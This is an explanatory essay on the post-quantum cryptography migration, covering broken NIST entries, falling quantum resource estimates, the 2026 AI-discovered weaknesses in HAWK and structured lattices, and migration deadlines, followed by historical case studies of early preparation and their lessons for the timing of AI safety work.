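SandboxAQ's *Recent Updates in PQC and Why We Should Learn to Love Cryptanalysis* describes the breaks of Rainbow and SIKE as good news. Public contests exist to find weak schemes before anyone relies on them, and neither scheme became a standard.

Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who helped to design several of the entries, is much more critical. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, counts an entry as broken if its smallest version is easier to crack than AES-128:

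| Group | Entries | Broken by November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted entries | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Those still unbroken after the first round | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Those NIST chose for the second round | 28 | 10 (36%) |

NIST's choices therefore did worse than the unbroken entries as a whole. Bernstein calculates that someone choosing at random would have had less than a 1% chance of doing so badly. He suggests that NIST may have cared more about speed than security.

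That calculation treats the entries as independent, and he admits that they weren't. One attack broke four of the ten failed choices, and another broke two more. If each of those groups counts as one scheme, 6 of NIST's 24 choices failed, compared with 2 of the 20 then-unbroken entries it rejected. Choosing at random would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. NIST's choices may also have attracted more attackers. So the evidence that NIST chose badly is weak.

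There is much stronger evidence that a few years of review are not enough. A quarter of the schemes that survived the first round failed later, and Rainbow lasted 17 years before it failed. If NIST had picked its winners in 2020, it might well have picked Rainbow. The contest worked partly because it was slow, whereas Mosca's rule is an argument for hurrying.

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in the Quantum World*, compares quantum computers to a universal lock pick and says that people would change their locks before burglars could try it. But an ordinary computer could break SIKE, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, in an hour. Mosca's rule doesn't account for the chance that the replacement is less secure than the original.

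The usual safeguard is hybrid encryption, in which two computers agree on one key with an elliptic curve and another with a post-quantum method, then combine them, so an attacker has to break both. Google and Cloudflare tested this on real web traffic in 2019, using a post-quantum method called SIKE. When researchers broke SIKE three years later, the elliptic curve still protected that traffic from ordinary computers, though a future quantum computer could read any of it that someone had recorded. The cryptologist Daniel J. Bernstein argues that everyone should use hybrids because so many post-quantum proposals have failed. Slashdot's *Cryptologist DJB Criticizes Push to Finalize Non-Hybrid Security for Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that in 2025 he accused the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, of pressing for standards without the elliptic-curve layer.

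A hybrid limits the damage if a replacement scheme proves insecure, but a secure replacement is still needed. After SIKE was broken, Doge Protocol warned that finding and analysing alternatives might take a decade if the remaining schemes also failed. In March 2025 NIST selected HQC as a backup for ML-KEM. HQC uses error-correcting codes, as McEliece did in 1978, so it should remain secure if someone finds a way to solve the lattice problems that ML-KEM relies on.

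## Post-quantum cryptography when new attacks arrived in 2026

For years, the people replacing RSA and elliptic curves were preparing for one kind of attacker, someone with a large quantum computer. In 2026 researchers again cut their estimates of how large that computer would have to be. AI models also began to find weaknesses in cryptography, including cryptography that was already protecting the internet.

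### How large a quantum computer would have to be

Qubits make frequent errors, so engineers would have to combine hundreds of physical qubits to make each reliable "logical" qubit. The size of the machine depends on how many logical qubits the calculation needs and how good the hardware is.

In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits could break a 2,048-bit RSA key in eight hours. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, reduced the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for under a week. He assumed the same hardware, with one error in every thousand operations, so the reduction came entirely from better methods.

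The most important of these builds on work from 2024 by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher. They showed that Shor's algorithm can run with fewer logical qubits than the key has bits, which people had widely assumed was impossible. Their method breaks the arithmetic into small pieces and keeps only an approximate answer. It needed about 2 trillion of the most resource-intensive operations, compared with 3 billion in the 2019 estimate, and Gidney cut the 2 trillion more than a hundredfold.

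In March 2026 a team led by Google published *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026). It estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, the kind Bitcoin uses, in minutes. Earlier estimates for elliptic curves were nearly 20 times as high. The new figure is about half of Gidney's from a year before, but the two aren't directly comparable because Gidney's was for RSA. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength, so a smaller machine can attack them.

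Other hardware might need even fewer qubits. In 2023 Élie Gouzien and colleagues estimated that about 126,000 "cat qubits" could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in nine hours. A cat qubit suppresses one of the two main kinds of error by itself, so engineers need fewer extra qubits for error correction.

| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 2,048-bit RSA | 20 million | 8 hours |
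| Gouzien and colleagues, 2023 | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 126,000 cat qubits | 9 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | 2,048-bit RSA | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |

The largest machines at the end of 2026 had at most a few thousand qubits, so even the cat-qubit design would need dozens of times as many. Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo (2025), in *Brace for impact*, considered several designs and concluded that someone could break Bitcoin's curve between 2027 and 2033. The early end of that range looks very optimistic. When they wrote, nobody had run the full attack even on a tiny curve of the same type. They published twenty practice curves, from 6 to 256 bits, so that people could follow progress. Results on these curves should be a better guide than the factoring records that Gutmann and Neuhaus matched with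 an abacus, although they won't reveal progress that a team keeps secret.

The estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break RSA fell twentyfold in six years, halving about every 17 months. The drop did not depend on better hardware, so anyone who timed their migration by watching only hardware would have missed it. The trend can't continue indefinitely, but it is a good reason to migrate before machines are nearly big enough.

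Babbush and colleagues did not publish their attack. They argue that it is now prudent to withhold the details of improved quantum attacks while still telling people how close the danger is. They instead released a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that they have a quantum program of the stated size without learning how it works. Szilárd asked physicists to hold back their results in 1939, but he had no way to convince outsiders that a hidden result was real.

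### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. They said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

The NSA (2026) nevertheless told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It described the discoveries as a threat "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. In OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call for a faster migration. British and Australian agencies also backed it, according to Kovacs's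 *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026).

Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement. Researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. According to the companies, the flaws are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

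Post-quantum cryptography had therefore become the recommended defence against an attack its designers had not planned for. The same thing happened with the smallpox vaccine and mpox, and both cases involved some luck. The new standards help because they replace the whole mathematical basis of public-key encryption, so it doesn't matter much whether a quantum computer or an AI model breaks the old one. But they leave shared-key methods such as AES in place, so they would not have helped if the models had found a serious weakness in AES.

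The discoveries also make Mosca's rule harder to apply. Its third number must now be the years until anyone can break the old encryption by any method, not just with a quantum computer, and nobody has forecast that.

### How serious are the weaknesses?

Only a small group knows which algorithms the new attacks affect. The agencies and companies have not named them, and Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that NIST named none in its only statement, on 3 December. He understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. Most academic cryptographers have kept quiet, so the most useful source of technical information is the NSA, which many of them distrust.

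The recommended remedy replaces public-key methods, so the weaknesses are presumably in RSA, elliptic curves or something related. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove several methods that people use to secure websites, sign software and run cryptocurrencies, and suggests that larger RSA keys might serve as a stopgap. That could mean the agency is less worried about RSA. But as Matishak and Martin point out, the guidance doesn't describe the listed methods as broken or weakened, and none of them had been approved for national security systems. The list may be unrelated to the discoveries.

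Anthropic and OpenAI's plans for their own systems are better evidence. Both companies had expected to finish migrating several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Moving the date forward is expensive and disruptive, so they probably take the findings seriously. But they may be reacting less to what their models have already found than to what they expect the next models to find.

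*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still wanted businesses to migrate quickly. This is only mildly reassuring, because those experts would not have been allowed to see such evidence if it existed. The official wording is also compatible with a fairly serious problem, since a threat that is not "immediate and widespread" could still affect a few systems now or most systems in five years.

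### HAWK loses half its strength

AI models had already weakened HAWK, one of the new defences. NIST asked for more signature schemes in 2022, partly because the ones it had chosen have large signatures, and HAWK was among the entries that reached the third round. The scheme disguises a very regular lattice, and an attacker has to recognise that the disguised lattice has the same shape as the original.

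Researchers had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, if someone could find it efficiently. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its Claude Mythos Preview model found such a symmetry. Several copies of the model worked on the problem. One dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, another worked out how to use it, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. The person supervising them was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly helped with project management. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

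The attack effectively halves the length of a HAWK key. For the smallest version, the expected work of finding the private key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break. The designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the key size, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, so they withdrew it from the contest.

In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close to succeeding. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of them, believes that only a modest step was missing. A human also reached similar results later the same week. If that person was working independently, the attack on HAWK would have been found at about the same time without Claude.

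Even so, experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, and a team can now make a serious attempt to break a scheme in days for $100,000. Such attempts give excellent feedback on schemes that nobody uses yet. Rainbow survived for 17 years before Beullens broke it, and a cheap attacker that could work continuously might have saved cryptographers much of that time.

Checking the results can take longer than finding them. In July Anthropic also announced an improved attack on a weakened form of AES, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous attack but still far from practical, since the attacker would need 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted with the same key. Claude took a week to find the method, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it and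 see whether it recovered the key.

### The lattice results

HAWK was only a candidate, but the four papers Anthropic published on 30 November concern the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which people already use.

The best practical attacks on ML-KEM ignore the regular structure that keeps its keys small. Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure, with a cost that grows much more slowly as the structured parts of the problem get larger. The difference is between exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, and what mathematicians call quasi-polynomial growth, such as n raised to the power log₂ n:

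| Size, n | Exponential cost | Quasi-polynomial cost |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁴ |
| 512 | 2⁵¹² | 2⁸¹ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁰⁰ |

These figures show why the result worries cryptographers, though they don't measure the work needed to attack ML-KEM. Cryptographers normally respond to a better attack by making keys longer, but longer keys add much less protection against an attack of the second kind.

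The exponent in the real algorithm contains far larger numbers. Anthropic had given the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) two weeks before publication. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the group calculated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-KEM. By comparison, the method of Babbush and colleagues needs at most 90 million of the most resource-intensive operations, or about 2²⁶, to break a 256-bit elliptic curve.

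ML-KEM's design also limits the damage. Its unknowns come in blocks of 256, and the new algorithm's advantage grows with block length. Stronger versions of ML-KEM use more blocks, from two in the smallest version to four in the largest, but the block length stays the same.

CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer. These follow from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. So far, they are also an improvement only in theory.

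Anthropic found no better attack of any kind on unstructured lattices, and some of its other findings strengthen the case for using them. Encryption built on unstructured lattices is less efficient, but cryptographers can fall back on it.

Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident in the math behind the two standards over the long run" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). That seems about right. The lattice results are much milder than the attack on SIKE, but SIKE never became a standard, and a replacement for ML-KEM would have to reach billions of devices.

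### Hybrids, diverse designs and agility

CIRG recommends continuing the migration, because a quantum computer could break the existing methods with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. It advises organisations to choose the highest security level each application can support. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises people who already use ML-KEM to do nothing for now, since they are more likely to expose data by making a mistake while changing keys in a hurry.

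CIRG also encourages hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. The usual hybrid, an elliptic curve with ML-KEM, is less reassuring after December. Confidence in structured lattices, on which ML-KEM relies, has slipped, and if the undisclosed weaknesses affect elliptic curves, the curve is a weaker backup than people thought. Adding a third scheme, such as HQC, would help, but the computers would have to exchange more data at the start of each connection.

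For the same reason, CIRG strongly recommends that NIST and other bodies standardise more public-key systems with diverse designs, even less efficient ones. NIST's earlier choices relied heavily on structured lattices, which are also used in FN-DSA, another signature scheme on its way to becoming a standard. NIST's decision to also select SLH-DSA and HQC, which do not use structured lattices, now looks like a very good one.

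CIRG's remaining advice is crypto-agility. Based on the NSA's list of actions, this means organisations need to inventory where they use cryptography and buy equipment with enough spare memory and processing power for methods that do not exist yet. A device designed for short elliptic-curve signatures may not have room for the much longer ML-DSA ones.

Agility can help whether the next attack comes from a quantum computer or an AI model, but it also creates risks. If a system accepts several methods, an attacker may be able to trick both sides into using the weakest. An attacker who can forge the signature on an update can also use the update mechanism to break into the system. This is why the NSA wants organisations to prioritise firmware signatures and the keys that manufacturers build into hardware, which may be impossible to change later.

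CIRG asked AI companies to tell cryptographers what the companies had tried, which systems resisted and how much effort went into each. Knowing that a powerful model had spent months failing to break a scheme would help in choosing a replacement. By 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI had published very little of this information about the undisclosed weaknesses. They had good reason to withhold a working method, but a list of the schemes that survived would be much less dangerous to publish.

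### What people had installed

Key exchange is well ahead of the rest of the migration. Ryan reports that most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, including Chrome and Safari, and that the messaging services Signal and iMessage use it in their designs. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, reported in October 2025 that most of the human traffic reaching it used post-quantum key agreement. This is the easiest part of the migration because a few companies control the main browsers and can change them with an ordinary software update.

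Signatures are much further behind. Software libraries are beginning to support ML-DSA, and some organisations use it to sign software and certificates, but few internet protocols use it. Replacing signatures has seemed less urgent and is harder to coordinate, since a website can't use a new kind of certificate until an authority will issue it and visitors' browsers will accept it.

This order of work was reasonable when everyone expected the first attacker to need a quantum computer that was years away. It will look less sensible if the undisclosed weaknesses let someone forge signatures without one.

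The deadlines vary a great deal:

| Systems | Deadline |
|---|---|
| New purchases for US national security systems | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google's systems | 2029 |
| Key exchange in the US government's most important civilian systems | 31 December 2030 |
| Signatures in the same systems | 31 December 2031 |
| Other US government systems | 2035 |

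The 2030 and 2031 dates come from Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed in June 2026. Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026) says they apply to "high-value assets" and "high-impact systems". Agencies almost certainly still have until 2035 to finish the full transition, as Matishak and Martin report. Otto reports that the order moved the deadline for the entire federal transition from 2035 to 2030, but the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) also limits the earlier dates to high-value assets.

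Much of the official work so far is planning. The order requires each agency to appoint someone to lead its migration, and the Commerce Department to complete a pilot project by the end of 2027. *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), directs agencies to decide which systems to migrate first and draw up a plan. NIST then published a transition report in October.

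Bitcoin has a harder problem, because no authority can order its users to upgrade. Babbush and colleagues count more than 1.7 million bitcoins in an old format that exposes the owner's public key. Active owners can move their coins once Bitcoin supports a post-quantum signature, but many of these coins probably belong to people who have died or lost their private keys. Nobody can move those coins for their owners, so they will stay exposed until someone steals them or the community agrees to destroy them.

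NIST published its standards more than two years before the December warnings, so defenders did not have to start designing a replacement during an emergency. Installing the replacement is a separate job, and an organisation that needs eight years to change its encryption would not finish until August 2032, even if it had started the day the standards came out.

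## When work began and how much of it survived

Of the eight defences, only the date repairs of the 1990s and the COVID-19 vaccines have clearly passed a real test. The others worked only in part, never faced the danger they were built for, or have yet to face it.

| Threat | Kind | Trigger | Lead time | Feedback beforehand | What people built | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air raids on Britain | Adapting enemy | Forecast of losing a war within ten years | 5 years (radar) | Good by day, poor by night | Radar network, gas masks | Tested and partly worked; masks never needed |
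| Atomic weapons | New technology | Szilárd's theory, then the discovery of fission | 11 years | Almost none | Secrecy among physicists | Tested and partly worked |
| Recombinant DNA | New technology | New laboratory methods | None | Little at first, good later | Laboratory safety rules | Never needed, as far as anyone can tell |
| Year 2000 problem | Fixed date | Known date | 3 to 5 years for most | Very good | Repaired programs | Tested and worked, at a disputed cost |
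| Asteroids | Rare natural event | Near miss in 1989, comet in 1994 | Unknown | Good for the search, one test of deflection | Catalogue, trial deflection | Still open |
| Germ attack | Adapting enemy | Anthrax letters, then a law | None | Often only from animals | Stockpile | Never needed for an attack; partly worked against mpox |
| Pandemic | Rare natural event | Research budgets, MERS | 15 years (modified mRNA) | Trials against other viruses | Vaccine platforms | Tested and worked |
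| Quantum code-breaking | New technology | Calculation of how long replacement takes | 10 years so far | Very good on designs, none from a real machine | New encryption standards | Still open |

These lead times depend on what counts as the start. The lead time for post-quantum cryptography would be ten years longer if the count began with the PQCrypto workshop of 2006 instead of NIST's contest. For germs and recombinant DNA there is no lead time, because harm could have occurred on the day work began. The same is true of asteroids, though the next large impact may be centuries away.

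Lead time, where it can be measured, is a poor guide to the result. Szilárd had eleven years and achieved little, while the radar scientists had five and were ready for the daylight raids. A better guide is whether people could get feedback on their work. The engineers who fixed date bugs could set a clock forward and see what failed. Szilárd could not find out whether keeping a particular result secret would slow Germany down, and the monkey studies of tecovirimat turned out to be misleading about mpox patients.

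This supports only part of the 2013 objection, which predicted that narrow work with little feedback would do worst. The date repairs were about as narrow as a defence can be, and they worked. Lack of feedback seems to have been the bigger handicap. But feedback is easier to get when people understand the threat well, and eight cases are too few to separate the effect of feedback from the effect of understanding.

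### What was still useful at the end

Much of the early work became obsolete, expired or was discredited before anyone needed it. Britain abandoned its sound reflectors, Szilárd's patent relied on the wrong physics, nearly all the newer smallpox vaccine expired, and by late 2023 cryptographers had broken nearly half the entries in NIST's contest.

The parts that lasted were often those a later defence could reuse. Radar operators joined an air defence organisation that dated from the First World War, and the army took over the physicists' system for reviewing papers. But general work did not always outlast narrow work. The two-proline spike came from narrow research on one coronavirus and survived because the next threat was a closely related virus. The vaccine factory in Baltimore was general capacity, but it failed when the government needed it.

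The asteroid catalogue has lasted best. Astronomers have to refine an orbit from time to time, but it doesn't expire like a vaccine.

### Four triggers

People started or sped up the work for four main reasons: a known date, a calculation of how long the work would take, a shock, and a law or budget.

Of these precedents, only the year 2000 problem had a known date, which let managers work out how late they could start. Most organisations waited until the last few years, long after repairs would have been cheapest, but engineers still repaired the critical systems in time.

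Calculations have the best record, though there are only two examples. One is Mosca's rule for when to start replacing encryption. The other, a rougher one, is A. P. Rowe's 1934 warning to the Air Ministry, which compared Britain's defences with a war that might come within ten years. Such calculations don't need an exact date for the danger, because a long job can already be late while the danger is still distant. But someone with authority has to act on them. Rowe's director set up a committee within five months, whereas cryptographers waited until 2015 for the NSA's announcement.

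Shocks prompted the most work. They include the anthrax letters, the comet that hit Jupiter and the Ebola epidemic that led to CEPI. The discovery of fission and the new way of joining DNA were also shocks, although they alarmed only specialists and had hurt nobody. Work that follows a shock comes too late for any victims of that shock but may be early for the next danger, as CEPI was for COVID-19.

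Public attention to a threat fades. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) gives the example of New Orleans, where Hurricane Betsy in 1965 led to a larger federal effort to improve the levees. The completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. In late 2006, 30 per cent of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent named flood protection as their top concern. Residents could give two answers in the first survey and only one in the second, which explains some of the fall, but surely not all of it.

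Laws and budgets usually came after a shock, and they mainly helped keep people working once the shock had worn off. They had to provide money to do this. Congress set aside $5.6 billion for BioShield, and companies signed contracts. Congress also told NASA to find smaller asteroids by 2020 but didn't provide an adequate budget, and NASA missed the deadline by a wide margin. DARPA's grants for genetic vaccines are a rare case of funding that started work without a recent disaster.

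Three warnings were public for about two decades before serious money followed:

- 18 years passed between the Alvarez paper on the dinosaurs and NASA's first asteroid goal;
- 22 years passed between Shor's algorithm and NIST's contest;
- about 25 years passed between Bob Bemer's first article on two-digit years and the main repairs.

Waiting did the most harm in the year 2000 problem, because programmers kept writing software with the same fault. Delay has probably mattered less in cryptography, because no quantum computer can yet break current encryption, though nobody knows how much traffic eavesdroppers have recorded to decrypt later.

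Early steps were often cheap. The Air Ministry released £10,000 for the first radar work, and as late as 2009 NASA was spending about $4 million a year on its asteroid search. Officials can fund steps like these without a public campaign. Larger programmes need political support, and one explanation for the delays is that voters don't provide it.

### Do voters reward prevention?

Healy and Malhotra tested this explanation on natural disasters in the United States, using data from about 3,100 counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county they compared the vote for the president's party with disaster damage and federal spending over the previous three years. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control. They also allowed for lasting differences between counties and for national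 swings, so their results depend on how spending changed within each county.

Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person in a county gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points there. Healy and Malhotra separately estimated that a 1 per cent rise in relief across the whole country would cost about $27,000 for each extra vote. Only direct payments to individuals won votes. Relief for collective purposes, such as clearing debris, didn't, and preparedness spending had no detectable effect.

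Yet the preparedness spending seems to have been an excellent investment. A 1 per cent increase over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, and preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so each extra dollar prevented:

(0.00105 × $47 billion) ÷ (0.01 × $670 million) = $7.37 of damage

Healy and Malhotra then added the benefits in later cycles, deducting for interest and wear on the defences, and got a total of about $15. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

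Later researchers often repeat the $15 figure, but it is rough. The margin of error on the 0.105 per cent alone puts it anywhere between about $3 and $27. The figure is also an average over the projects the government chose to fund, and the next project on the list may well be worth less. The money went on familiar dangers such as floods and fires, so the estimate can't be applied to a danger nobody has seen.

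In *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, Morvan and Paty (2024) found the same voting pattern in French municipal elections between 2008 and 2020. Prevention plans reduced the effect of disasters on local budgets, but voters did not reward mayors for the plans.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, while only 20 per cent chose relief. The respondents also rated imaginary governors, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief. A second survey in 2023, after worry about COVID-19 had declined, again found a strong preference for prevention.

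To check whether people vote as they tell pollsters they will, Gilens and colleagues also looked at state ballot measures on preventing natural disasters. Of the measures that legislatures had put on general election ballots, voters approved 82 per cent of those on disaster prevention and 75 per cent overall. But the 82 per cent is nine measures out of eleven, and some of the votes followed a recent disaster. Both sides cite a Californian flood bond that passed in 2006. Gilens and colleagues treat it as evidence that people do vote as they say they will, while Healy and Malhotra think it passed because voters had just seen in Katrina what a broken levee could do.

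Experiments suggest voters don't dislike prevention. In *Prevention or relief?* (2026), Americans who read about a fictional community facing a flood supported prevention at least as much as relief. In *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (2023), Hartmann asked people in rural Malawi to choose between imaginary candidates. Respondents gave more credit for relief efforts than for preparedness efforts, but when they learned that the preparedness had worked, they valued it about as much as effective relief.

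The most likely explanation is that voters like prevention but seldom notice it. An experimenter tells them what a candidate did, and sometimes whether it worked, but in a real election nobody sees the flood damage that a levee prevented. An exception in Mexico City fits this explanation. *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy* (Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez, 2025) found that a programme to help households cope with water shortages gained votes for the party in charge. Those households seem to have relied less on poor water sources, a change they could notice for themselves.

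### A wider search for early action

In its 2020 survey, AI Impacts looked for people who had acted decades before a severe threat without wide scientific support or feedback. Its researcher Rick Korzekwa spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads, which ranged from Switzerland's mountain fortifications to preparations for a religious apocalypse.

He scored them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria: the severity of the threat and the six handicaps that critics see in AI safety work. Two of those handicaps, starting years in advance and having little feedback, had weights of 20 and 10 out of a total of 44.

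Korzekwa found no clear example. Szilárd, whom he scored for comparison, came top with 7.24, and the average was 5.6. Six cases seemed worth more study, among them:

- Alexander Fleming's warning about antibiotic resistance in 1945;
- the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty;
- preparations for solar storms that could damage power grids;
- efforts to protect the Cavendish banana from a fungus;
- Open Quantum Safe, an open-source project on post-quantum cryptography.

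He found feedback even where he had expected very little. The Swiss could learn which weapons and tactics worked by watching other countries' wars, and people preparing for Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes. AI Impacts offers two interpretations. Feedback may be plentiful in most fields, in which case people preparing for advanced AI should expect some too. Or AI may be a rare exception, as some researchers argue, because people would have to control it correctly on the first attempt.

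We can't tell from the survey which is right. A third possibility is that projects without feedback tend to end early and leave few records, so a half-hour search won't find them. Katrina also shows that people can have feedback and still fail to use it.

The scores deserve little weight. One person gave them all, and AI Impacts calls them highly subjective. More than half the cases would have outscored Szilárd's at the top of their estimated ranges. Earliness and lack of feedback make up about two-thirds of the total weight, so a project scores lower if its members got feedback as they worked. Being right does not raise the score, and *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 book that wrongly predicted mass famine, scored 5.99, ahead of both Asilomar and the year 2000 repairs.

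Half an hour is also too short to catch mistakes. Doctors were already finding penicillin-resistant staphylococci in hospitals in the 1940s, but AI Impacts believed Fleming's warning came more than 20 years before anyone documented resistant bacteria. This was partly why the warning was the highest-scoring lead.

Korzekwa could not score the 2006 PQCrypto workshop because 45 minutes of searching turned up too little information. The workshop took place long before governments showed much interest, and it may be closer to what he was looking for than most of the cases he did score. But cryptographers could already get feedback by attacking one another's designs, so the workshop might not have scored better than Szilárd's case either.

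### What eight chosen cases cannot show

Carl Shulman's warning about Muehlhauser and Sinick's list of forecasters also applies to these eight cases, because people remember them for a reason. Suppose there have been 100 early preparations and ten worked. If historians remember eight of the successes but only nine of the 90 failures, the recorded success rate will be eight out of 17, or 47 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent. The preparedness paradox could also bias the record the other way. Even a random sample of eight would be too small. If four of them worked, the true rate could be anywhere from about 16 to 84 per cent.

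Forgotten failures also affect the comparison of triggers. Calculation may look like a good trigger only because nobody remembers the people who calculated carefully and started early but prepared for the wrong thing, or who gave a director a warning like Rowe's and were ignored.

It is also hard to know what would have happened without the work. Some cases have rough comparisons, such as CureVac's unmodified mRNA vaccine or the countries that did little about the Y2K bug. The gas masks and the Asilomar rules have none. Chance matters too. Ord points out that if a technology like the atomic bomb were developed again, the outcome might be different.

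Studies of forecasting have a similar weakness. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that very few researchers had designed their studies to show what makes a forecast accurate. A better way to study early preparation would be to choose a field, list every long-range warning published in it, and find out what happened to each. NIST's contest comes closest, because NIST published every complete entry before anyone knew which would fail.

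## What the cases imply for the timing of AI safety work

People draw at least four conflicting lessons about AI from histories like these. Each depends on premises that held in some of the eight cases and failed in others.

| Advice | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Start early, because deployment takes longer than invention | Installing the defence takes years, the danger could arrive first, and a defence designed now will still fit |
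| Wait, because nobody knows what form the threat will take | Early work would probably aim at the wrong thing, and enough time will remain once people know better |
| Build general capacity first | Many threats are missing from the list, and the capacity will work against them in time |
| Leave much of the work to later AI tools | The tools will be good at this work, people can trust them, and they will arrive before the danger |

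### Starting early because deployment is slow

Post-quantum cryptography is the strongest precedent for starting early, since writing the standards took eight years and installing them may take a large organisation another eight. But cryptographers could check their designs against an exact description of the attack. Much alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, concerns systems whose workings nobody knows in advance, so a method designed early is much less likely to suit them.

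AI also differs in which part of deployment is slow. An AI company can change its own models quickly, and a software update can put a new model in front of billions of people, as the philosopher Seth Lazar points out in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Hospitals, power companies and governments take much longer to protect themselves. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) includes the example of smoking, which society took decades to act on after the harm was widely understood.

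The time available to build defences depends on how fast a dangerous capability spreads. The first model to have it is expensive, but matching that model soon gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, according to Bernardi and colleagues, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the interval between the first such model and wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this interval, which is often only a couple of years, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

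If the buffer lasts two years and water companies need five to secure their systems, they must start three years before any model has the capability. They therefore need a forecast of when that will happen. Toner recommends better forecasting and modest delays in releasing models openly. She is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years.

Forecasts have tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes about half the time. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that this measure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, the estimate had risen from five hours to 12 with a new model, and Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities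 (again)*.

From 2019 to 2025, the length of tasks that models can do, measured by how long they take a person, doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Suppose models can do 12-hour tasks, and a defence has to be ready when they can do tasks that take a person four working weeks, or 160 hours, which is about 3.7 doublings away. Defenders would have about 26 months if task length doubles every seven months, but only about 13 if it doubles every 3.6 months.

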